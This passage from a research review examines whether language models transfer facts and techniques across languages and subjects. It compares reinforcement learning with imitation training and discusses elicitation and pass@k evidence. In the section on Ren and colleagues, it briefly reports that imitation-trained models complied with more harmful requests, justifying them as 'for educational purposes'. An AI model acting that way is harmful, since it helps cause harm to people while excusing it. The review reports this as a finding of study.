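Whichever account is right, a developer trying to keep a fact out of a model has to decide how much text to delete. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers deleted passages that a model had memorised and trained a new one without them. When they deleted only exact matches of 50 tokens, the new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages word for word. When they deleted anything that shared even five tokens in a row with the passages, it could complete about 1%. Near-copies and predictable patterns could account for much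 of this, so it is not strong evidence of inference, but it does show that a model can still reproduce many passages after only long exact matches are deleted.

Grammar is a harmless example of knowledge spread across many training documents. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct, but it would be wrong with "herself". Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 such grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they estimated how much each training sentence contributed to the model's preference for the correct form. They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern itself, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the text), and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than it did after deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar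 length and vocabulary.

The deleted sentences often shared part of the pattern's structure. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, deleting this indirect evidence did more damage than deleting 60,000 direct examples. A developer who removed only the direct examples would therefore miss much of what the model learns from. Finding the indirect evidence required test questions about the knowledge being removed, so this method can't protect against facts that nobody has thought of.

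### Facts carried from English to Persian

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts learned in one language become available in another. They did this by removing evidence from the training data, whereas the hidden-city experiments added it. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text, with some English to stop it forgetting. Then they tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died.

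A correct answer in Persian could have come from the English text, the Persian text, or a lucky association, such as a Persian name suggesting an Iranian city. The researchers deleted the facts from the Persian text so the model couldn't learn them there. They also chose wrong options close to the truth to make lucky associations less helpful. For a country's capital, these might include its largest other city. Random guessing among the five options would get 20% right, but the English-only model got 26.0% right in Persian, so 26.0% is a more realistic baseline.

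| Persian training text | All facts right in Persian | Of facts it got right in English | Of facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject named only in neutral sentences | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
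| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The last row is the control. Deleting random sentences made no real difference, so the losses in the rows above came from removing the facts, not from training on less text. The third row is relevant to the surprise party. The model still did well after every sentence that stated a fact was removed, even on facts it did not know in English. Oji and colleagues suspect it learned these facts from documents that mention the subject in one sentence and the answer in another.

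Deleting every sentence that named the subject removed that advantage, along with 8.5% of the Persian text. The model then got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 24.4% of the others. Some of that gap could exist because certain facts are easy to guess in any language, but the English-only model had a gap of only 3.4 points (27.5% compared with 24.1%). The same subtraction as for the transfer effect gives (39.9 − 27.5) − (24.4 − 24.1), or about 12 points.

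We can estimate the share of facts that carried over by assuming that the model always answers those correctly and guesses the rest with 24.4% success. If x is that share, then x + 0.244(1 − x) = 0.399, so x is about a fifth. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the correct English answers were lucky guesses. The model did best on common subjects. Its accuracy stayed near the guessing rate for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English, and reached 46 to 51% for those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times.

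These results come from one small model and two languages with different scripts. The strictest deletion also removed the Persian spelling of the subject's name, so the model had to connect an unfamiliar string of letters to a person who appeared in its training data only in English. Putting the names back in neutral sentences should have helped, but it lowered the scores, perhaps because the model learned to associate the names with those uninformative sentences.

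### Why a technique might travel differently

To answer in Persian using a fact it learned in another language, a model needs only the right link between two names, because the answer is the same in both languages. Without that link, the model can't work out from the Persian text where Einstein died. Transferring a technique depends less on a single link. Data from the new domain can show whether the technique works there, and a model that applies it correctly can compute answers it never stored.

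The functions task offers some support for this difference. Treutlein's models were trained only to compute f(x) from x, yet they could often work out x from f(x), a kind of reversal that models usually cannot do with facts like "Plato taught Aristotle". Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded because the functions were simple and they already knew how to invert a function. A rule that a model can compute with seems more flexible than an arbitrary fact.

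In another respect, a technique is harder to transfer between domains than a fact is between languages. Einstein has a standard name in Persian, but no dictionary gives the financial equivalent of heat, so the model has to notice that a heat problem and a finance problem have the same form. Lampinen and colleagues argue that models mostly learn what their training task makes explicit, and use it later only when something in the new task cues it. They count poor transfer between languages as an example. If the same limit applies to techniques, a model taught to solve the heat equation may use the method only when the problem mentions heat.

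## Training on one subject and testing on another

To find out whether a model uses what it learned in one subject on problems from another, researchers usually train an existing model further on the first subject and compare its scores on the second before and after. This costs far less than pretraining a new model, and existing models, unlike the vintage ones, can solve hard problems. But they were already trained on text about every subject in the test, so elicitation is hard to rule out.

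### One training step

The further training is usually reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used a typical setup with mathematics problems. In each step, the model receives 512 problems and writes 16 attempts at each. A program gives an attempt 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the others at the same problem:

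advantage = (points for this attempt − average points) ÷ standard deviation of the points

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right attempts slightly more probable and those in the wrong attempts slightly less probable. A limit on the size of each change keeps one lucky attempt from altering the model too much. Cheng and colleagues ran 200 of these steps, using about 1.6 million attempts.

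The model never sees a worked solution. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect, so this training cannot reinforce a method that the model never tries. The main alternative is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model, and can therefore introduce methods it would not have tried.

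### From puzzles to mathematics

The clearest positive result comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They started with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. They then trained it only on four kinds of logic puzzle, such as Bridges, in which the player connects islands with the right number of bridges, and tested it on competition mathematics.

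The starting model solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reinforce. The researchers therefore first trained the model to imitate correct puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then applied reinforcement learning in two versions. The ordinary version rewarded correct solutions and, to a lesser degree, partly correct ones. The other gave a bonus to correct solutions whose reasoning the model would have been unlikely to produce before reinforcement learning.

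| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

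To explain the gains, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label the steps in the model's written reasoning as one of nine types, such as computing, checking, hypothesising or backtracking. On the hard mathematics problems, the starting model averaged 2.8 steps per attempt and almost never checked its work. After imitating puzzle solutions, it averaged 19.6 steps, including 4 checks, and had begun to propose ideas and abandon them.

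Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the average length of the longest unbroken run of computing, checking and setting up from 3.2 stretches to 6.6. But hypothesising fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The researchers suggest that once a model is good at these puzzles, its first approach is usually right, so changing course wastes effort, whereas on hard mathematics the first approach often fails. The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and raised hypothesising to about 60% of its own.

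*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that such steps carry over when a model learns by imitation. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on mathematics solutions raised it to only 17.0% when the researchers had removed the exploratory reasoning and kept the final steps. The exploration therefore seems to have mattered more than the subject. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, hardly improved at mathematics after the Countdown training.

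Hypothesising and backtracking are techniques, though very general ones. The evidence that they caused the gain from 29% to 36% is weak. The version trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version did not. On these problems, a pattern of trying and abandoning an approach appeared in 3 of its 24 successful attempts and 8 of its 488 failures. The pattern was more common in the successes, but 21 of the 24 did not contain it.

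The size of the gain is also uncertain. OlymMATH-Hard has 100 problems, so the bonus amounts to seven problems. The researchers reported the version from the point in training where its mathematics score peaked, which makes a high figure more likely. They also state that after the full training the model solved 29 problems it had previously failed and failed 5 it had previously solved. That would be a net gain of 24 problems, but the table shows 20.

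A larger doubt is that the gains in mathematics may have come from the teacher model rather than the puzzles. The imitation stage produced 39 of the 43 points gained on AIME 2025 at pass@32, and its teacher was already good at mathematics. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models improved at mathematics when a teacher corrected their answers to questions about programming or science, without any mathematics questions. The puzzle solutions may likewise have passed on the teacher's general way of working.

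Stronger models have less room to improve on the second subject. *SAT-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on logic problems and raised its score on a separate set of puzzles from 33.9% to 59.9%. The model's average score on AIME 2025 rose only from 86.7% to 88.3%. Given eight attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, it solved 28 at least once, both before and after training.

### Which subjects gain

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested transfer in both directions between each pair of four subjects, including puzzles and mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

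| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model got better at mathematics whatever subject it trained on, but it improved greatly at logic or puzzles only when it trained on that same subject. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining but few puzzles, so almost any training could bring out its mathematical ability. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern across six subjects, with mathematics, programming and science improving easily with training on other subjects.

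The first column of the table fits this explanation well. Training on logic improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. If the gain came from techniques specific to the training subject, training on mathematics should have helped much more. With puzzles as the control task, the transfer effect from logic to mathematics is 24.2 − 3.4, or about 21 points. This effect is large, but elicitation could account for most of it.

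Some of the science gains are probably only improvements in how the model formats its answers. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. It scored 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, both still worse than guessing. Only training on science or puzzles raised its score above 25%.

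The order of training also matters. In Yang's experiments, a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25% on the science test, while one trained on mathematics and then science scored 41%. Training on a later subject can therefore hide or undo a gain from an earlier one.

### The same training in two models

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested both on 14 tasks outside mathematics. On 8 of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. For example, Qwen's score on a planning test rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, while Gemma's fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

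The comparison was uneven. Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to set out an answer. Gemma also learned less from the mathematics training, improving by 2 points on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, while Qwen improved by 12. Where the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, a few of the changes were under one point. Even so, a gain outside mathematics in one model does not reliably predict how the same training will affect another.

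To explain such differences, Cheng and colleagues treat answering as two steps, choosing a strategy and then choosing how to carry it out. In an idealised version of the training, the model keeps only the strategies that the training problems support most, in the same proportions as before. Suppose that on a new task a model picks strategy A 10% of the time, B 10% and C 80%, and that mathematics supports only A and B. After training, the model has gained no new strategy, but it picks A and B half the time each. If it always carries out its strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 10% to 50% if the task requires A, and falls from 80% to zero if the task requires C.

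Real training is less extreme. When Cheng's group compared 16 attempts per question before and after training, Qwen's average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that didn't appear in the 16 attempts before training, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the model couldn't have used it then.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

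Many researchers came to believe that models learn generalisable skills through reinforcement learning but memorise when trained by imitation. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and another was trained by reinforcement learning using only the answers.

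| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

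The two copies were close in mathematics, but the copy trained by imitation was worse at programming and much worse at the last two tasks. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, broke the difference down into five skills: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. After reinforcement learning, the models' skills were fairly even. After imitation, a model could triple its score at finding errors while getting worse at listing cases. These results don't independently confirm Huan's, because the larger models Bai's group tested were Huan's own. Bai and colleagues also found that both kinds of training produced limited gains outside mathematics.

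Part of the contrast comes from how the tests score answers. HaluEval's questions are yes-or-no, so a model that had forgotten everything would still get about half right by guessing. A score of 2.3% means the imitator hardly ever gave an answer the scorer could use. That is a fault in a product, but it shows little about which techniques carried over.

The measured gain also depends on the starting score. Cheng's group and Huan's group began with the same Qwen model, but Cheng's group measured 54.3% on the planning test before training, while Huan's measured 10.7%. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the two groups' models scored almost the same (66.1% and 65.4%), so the gain in planning was about 12 points for Cheng's group and 55 for Huan's. Cheng's group did not reproduce Huan's gains in following instructions and spotting invented facts. Their model got worse at both after reinforcement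 learning.

Two later studies argue that the models trained by imitation had not been tested fairly. Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak results after one pass through about 20,000 mathematics solutions, then continued for eight passes. Scores in other subjects often fell at first, so stopping early would have shown only the decline, but they later recovered and exceeded the starting model's. By the end, Qwen3-14B-Base had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% in science and from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming.

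Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that a model trained by reinforcement learning usually learns from far more attempts than one trained by imitation. In their setup, the reinforcement learning model generated eight attempts per problem, while the imitation model was trained on one correct solution. When they trained the imitation model on as many attempts as the reinforcement learning model, about 138,000, it performed as well as that model outside mathematics. Most of these attempts had wrong final answers, but including the wrong ones still helped, perhaps because they contained correct intermediate steps.

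The larger sets also covered more of the 138 solution methods that Hou and colleagues identified, including rare ones. As the sets grew, the trained models used the rare methods more often on problems outside mathematics and solved more problems with them. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that particular methods carry over, although another language model did the labelling. The imitation-trained model that finally beat reinforcement learning got 90% of its examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, so it still depended on that method.

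Ren's study also bears on whether capabilities generalise further than alignment. After imitating long mathematics solutions, the models reasoned better in new subjects but also complied with more harmful requests, sometimes reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Soares would expect this result. But these were base models that nobody had yet trained to refuse, so they had little alignment to generalise.

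### Whether the ability was already there

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the best-known case that reinforcement learning only elicits what a model can already do. Their argument relies on pass@k. If a model solves a problem on a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

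A hypothetical test has two problems. The base model solves one on 10% of attempts and the other on 2%, so its pass@1 is 6%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@256 is nearly 100%. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers the rate on the harder one to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better when each problem got one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. With 128 attempts on one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.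 Training a model to imitate a stronger teacher, by contrast, did enable it to solve problems that the base model could not.

In the puzzle experiment, the imitation stage may have taught the model something new, but its teacher already knew mathematics. The reinforcement stage had no such teacher, but Yue's objection applies most strongly to this kind of training. Maniparambil and colleagues reply that pass@32 rose, so the model could solve more problems, not just solve the same ones more reliably. But 32 attempts are few compared with the hundreds Yue used, and the starting model already solved 16% of the problems within 32 attempts. Giving the starting model 1,024 attempts would test their claim much better.

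Experiments with meaningless rewards strengthen the objection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Leakage may explain much of this, since the model could fill in the rest of the wording for 54.6% of the test's problems after seeing the first 60% of each. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which used newly generated calculations, only correct rewards reliably improved the same model.

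But leakage can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on prompts that asked it to solve a mathematics problem but had random tokens in place of the problem, and they assigned the rewards at random. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real, newly generated arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Most runs gained less. Without the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, no run scored above 23%.

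So a model can improve at mathematics without seeing a mathematics problem or learning which answers are right. The puzzle study needs the same control, in which a copy of the model goes through the reinforcement stage on the same puzzles but with random rewards. If that copy improved just as much at mathematics, the gain would not depend on learning to solve puzzles.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), however, found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The model also stopped solving other problems, which can hide these gains in a total score. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solved only rarely.

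Cheng's group found that training Qwen only on mathematics raised its pass@1024 on BoxNet, a planning task, from 34% to 51%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, its pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%, although its pass@1 more than doubled. The gains tended to come on tasks that the base model could rarely solve, which agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning adds most at the edge of a model's competence.

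No number of attempts can fully settle the question. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises that to once in 100. Its pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Studies of the network's internals have not settled the question either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were nearly absent early in training and grew as it continued.

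### A control that did harm

A badly chosen control can make transfer look larger or cleaner than it is. Schröder (2026), in *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, trained Qwen3-4B to edit files with Vim, a text editor controlled by typed commands. A larger model wrote practice tasks from the Vim manual and supplied most of the solutions, and a program kept only the solutions that produced the right file. The final test used 100 tasks written by people. This is near transfer, but a badly chosen control would cause the same problem in a test of transfer between distant subjects.

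The untrained model passed none of its attempts at the examination. After training on all the checked solutions, it passed 22 of 1,200 attempts, and adding a set of harder practice tasks raised this to 42. To test whether the model had improved only by learning to operate the editor, Schröder trained another copy on the same solutions but swapped the requests between tasks, so the commands no longer matched the requests. This copy passed none of its 1,200 attempts.

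Training on swapped requests taught the model to ignore what it was asked, so this copy's examination result does not show that familiarity with the editor is worthless. On new tasks of the kind used for practice, the copy passed 9 attempts, whereas the untrained model passed 133. The examination could not reveal this damage because the untrained model already scored zero on it. Schröder calls the control "destructive, not neutral" and concludes only that transfer requires solutions that match their requests.

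On the practice-type tasks, the properly trained model passed 62.5% of attempts, the untrained model about 11%, and the control under 1%. The gain is about 51 points over the untrained model and about 62 over the control. The extra 10 or so points arise because the control's training made it worse than the untrained model. A safer control would keep every request matched to its solution but use a different tool, such as a spreadsheet. That would teach the model to follow requests and use commands without teaching it anything about Vim.

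### Better answers and discoveries

A model that solves more competition maths problems after practising puzzles has improved in a second subject, but it has not yet made the kind of discovery that matters for oversight. The algebra and number theory in its solutions came from pretraining, and the puzzles taught it at most some general habits, such as checking a result or giving up on a failed idea. A person had also posed each problem, made sure it had an answer, and presented it as mathematics, so the model did not have to recognise that a method from elsewhere might apply.

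These studies also train on thousands of problems that require many methods, so a higher score can't be traced to any one method. Stronger evidence would come from experiments that teach one model a specific method, withhold it from an otherwise identical model, and look for that method in both models' answers to problems from another field.

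## Teaching a single technique and tracing its use

Researchers who teach a model a specific technique know what to look for when they test the model on a different kind of problem. Several groups have done this with tasks they invented, so that these were unlikely to appear in the model's pretraining data.

### An algorithm in an invented language

In the 2010 browser game *Manufactoria*, players build factories that sort robots carrying strips of coloured tape. A factory has only two kinds of machine. One removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot down a path that depends on that colour, and the other adds a colour at the back. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. Solutions to the original game existed only as pictures, so no model could have trained on programs in this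 language.

In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot if the robot's tape contains a certain pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, solved none of these puzzles with 128 attempts at each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, so its true success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Reinforcement learning that rewards only complete solutions therefore had no successes to reinforce. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test tape that a program sorted correctly, then switched after about 100 steps to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved every test puzzle.

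Elicitation alone is a poor explanation for such a large change, but the algorithm may not have been new to the model. Sun and colleagues note that the puzzles resemble the design of finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science. To find a five-colour pattern, such a machine only has to track how much of the pattern it has matched. The model may have learned to express a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar language. That would still be transfer from computer science to the game, but it took hundreds of steps of practice in the target domain. On a harder family of puzzles, the same kind of partial credit never led to a complete solution.

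A further experiment tested transfer between puzzles more directly. Two copies of the model trained on some basic puzzles and then on different intermediate ones. One copy practised recognising tapes that fit a repeating pattern, and the other practised reading the colours as binary digits and accepting the tape if the number was large enough. Both then trained on the original puzzles, with no partial credit. The copy trained on patterns learned to solve nearly all of them, while the copy trained on binary numbers stayed at a low score.

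The comparison is well designed because both copies had practised the same language on puzzles of similar difficulty, with 560 examples for one and 535 for the other. General improvement and familiarity with the format therefore can't easily explain the difference. But the comparison tests only near transfer, since everything took place inside one game, and it covers only one pair of puzzle families.

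### How far a learned skill stretches

The same researchers trained the model to write programs that predict where a ball will be as it bounces inside a polygon. The training problems covered six complications, including gravity, a rotating container and several balls, but never combined two of them. The model's programs were right 70 to 85% of the time on new problems as hard as those in training, 50 to 75% on slightly harder problems, 15 to 50% at the next level of difficulty, and less than 10% at the level above that.

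The model did surprisingly well on problems that combined two complications, such as gravity and a moving container. Its share of correct programs rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70%. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a program can often handle two complications by joining two pieces of code.

The model's score stayed near zero on scenes set up so that the ball repeats the same path forever. The researchers classify these scenes as requiring a new kind of solution, but the ball obeys the same laws of motion as before, so a correct general simulation would get them right too. The failures may therefore come from fragile code, and they are weak evidence that the model lacked a necessary idea.

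### A worked pair of problems

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same group, applies the same three tests to mathematics. The group wrote programs that generate 40 types of problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on easy problems of chosen types, then tested it on harder versions, on problems that combine two types, and on problems that look familiar but need a different approach.

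In one pair, the training problems include finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961. Euclid's algorithm does this by repeated division. At each step, the divisor and the remainder become the next pair of numbers:

21385 = 7 × 2961 + 658

2961 = 4 × 658 + 329

658 = 2 × 329 + 0

The last remainder before zero, 329, is the answer. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The same algorithm works:

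x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = x(x⁴ − 3x² − 4) + (4x³ − x² + 4x − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x/4 + 1/16)(4x³ − x² + 4x − 1) − (63/16)(x² + 1)

4x³ − x² + 4x − 1 = (4x − 1)(x² + 1) + 0

Constant multiples don't matter here, so the answer is x² + 1. A person who understood why the algorithm works for whole numbers could apply it to polynomials almost unchanged.

The benchmark treats the test problem as a combination of two skills, so the model also practised finding the roots of polynomials. Training did not improve its performance on problems like this one. But the practice on roots may have been misleading. In the example training problem, the task is to find real roots, and x² + 1 has none. The first polynomial's only real root is 1, and the second's are 2 and −2. A model that compared the real roots would find no match and give the wrong answer. So this failure does not show that the model could not combine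 what it had learned.

Other combinations did improve. For two of them, the researchers checked which skills were responsible by retraining the model with one or both of the relevant skills replaced by other mathematics.

| Skills practised | Score on polygon rotation combined with pattern counting | Score on matrix rank combined with letter arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 30% |
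| Both relevant skills | 20% | 38% |
| One relevant skill and one other | 7% or 10% | 29% or 35% |
| Two other skills | 2% | 12% |

In the polygon column, relevant practice raised the score by 15 points and unrelated practice lowered it by 3, a difference of 18 points. In the matrix column, the difference is 26 points, but 18 of them come from unrelated practice lowering the score. Schröder's experiment with Vim had the same flaw. Each combined test also had only 20 to 50 problems, so a gain of 15 points amounts to three to eight problems.

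On problems that required a different approach, the scores mostly stayed near zero, and in one case training lowered the score. The model practised finding the rank of a matrix, which is the number of rows that are independent of one another, and improved by 56 points on ordinary matrices. But on matrices with special patterns, its score fell from 70% to about 40%. One such pattern was a chessboard of ones and zeros, which has only two different rows and therefore has rank 2 however large it is. A model that has just learned a technique may therefore apply it where a simpler method would do better.

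### Combining functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) think models like the one in *OMEGA* failed to combine skills because nothing in their training rewarded combining them. To test this, they wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function adds a reversed copy to the end of the string, which turns "cab" into "cabbac". Another reduces repeated neighbouring letters to one, which then turns "cabbac" into "cabac".

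Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It wrote worked answers with the definitions in the prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct answers with the definitions removed, so it had to rely on what it had learned about each name. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a subset of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

After practising on single functions, the model scored about 90% on them, but under 25% on pairs and almost nothing on triples. After practising on pairs, it scored 64% on new pairs. Its score also rose from 5% to about 30% on triples and from 1% to 15% on groups of four, neither of which it had practised. When it instead repeatedly imitated its own correct answers to pairs, it scored only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on triples.

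The model still did worse on larger combinations. If errors at each function were independent, a model that solves 64% of pairs would solve about 51% of triples (0.64 to the power 1.5) and 41% of groups of four. The actual scores were far lower, perhaps because some of the functions make the string longer and harder to follow.

The researchers then tested the same skill on Countdown. With the numbers 95, 14 and 18, for example, a player can reach a target of 99 by calculating 95 + 18 − 14. No model had any reinforcement learning on Countdown, but some had learned its basic moves by imitation.

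| Learned by imitation | Reinforcement learning on strings | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Failed | Failed |
| Strings and Countdown | None | About 17% | Near 0% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | About 20% | Near 0% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | About 35% | About 6% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions added 3 points, so reinforcement learning in general probably accounts for at most 3 of the 18 points gained. The other 15 seem to come from practice at combining functions. Strings and arithmetic have little in common on the surface, so this is one of the better demonstrations that a chosen skill can transfer between subjects. However, the experiment lacks a control task on which combining would be useless, so practice on pairs may have made the model more persistent at everything.

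It is also unclear what the model learned. Before practising pairs, it ignored one of the functions in more than half of its answers to triples, and this error disappeared after practice. But the model had just trained on about 116,000 examples that each contained one function, which could easily have taught it to stop after one. Llama's pretraining included a lot of computer code, where functions inside functions are common, so reinforcement learning may have restored an ability that the earlier fine-tuning had suppressed. Yuan and colleagues found that the trained model's lead over the fine-tuned model on groups of five functions grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. This is evidence that reinforcement learning did more than elicit an existing ability, but they didn't make the comparison with the original Llama. Giving the original Llama the definitions of five functions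 and asking it to combine them would settle whether it already had the ability.

### Whether a model must practise combining

Several later experiments also found that practicing skills separately is often not enough to learn to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on three-part problems to 69%, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills does little to improve performance on combined tasks.

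Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model on chains of algebra problems with three to five parts. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these longer chains when the model had already imitated some two-part examples, but achieved nothing when it had imitated only single problems, even though it could do every step. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan's group. Llama may have already learned to combine functions during pretraining, which could explain the difference.

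Researchers can remove this doubt by choosing what goes into pretraining. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, researchers pretrained a small transformer only on chains of simple rules for replacing symbols, in a system where a program can check every step. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. This supports Yuan's side of the argument, at least for small models. How easily the parts combine probably matters too, since the programs for bouncing balls combined without practice.

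### Teaching the search for counterexamples

All these techniques come from puzzles or short calculations. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) taught a method used in every branch of mathematics, disproving a general claim by finding a case where it fails. They took true theorems and removed one condition from each. A simple illustration is the theorem that adding one to any odd prime gives an even number. Without "odd", the claim is false, and the counterexample is 2. This produced 4,707 false claims from six branches of university mathematics, each with a program that checks whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and breaks the conclusion.

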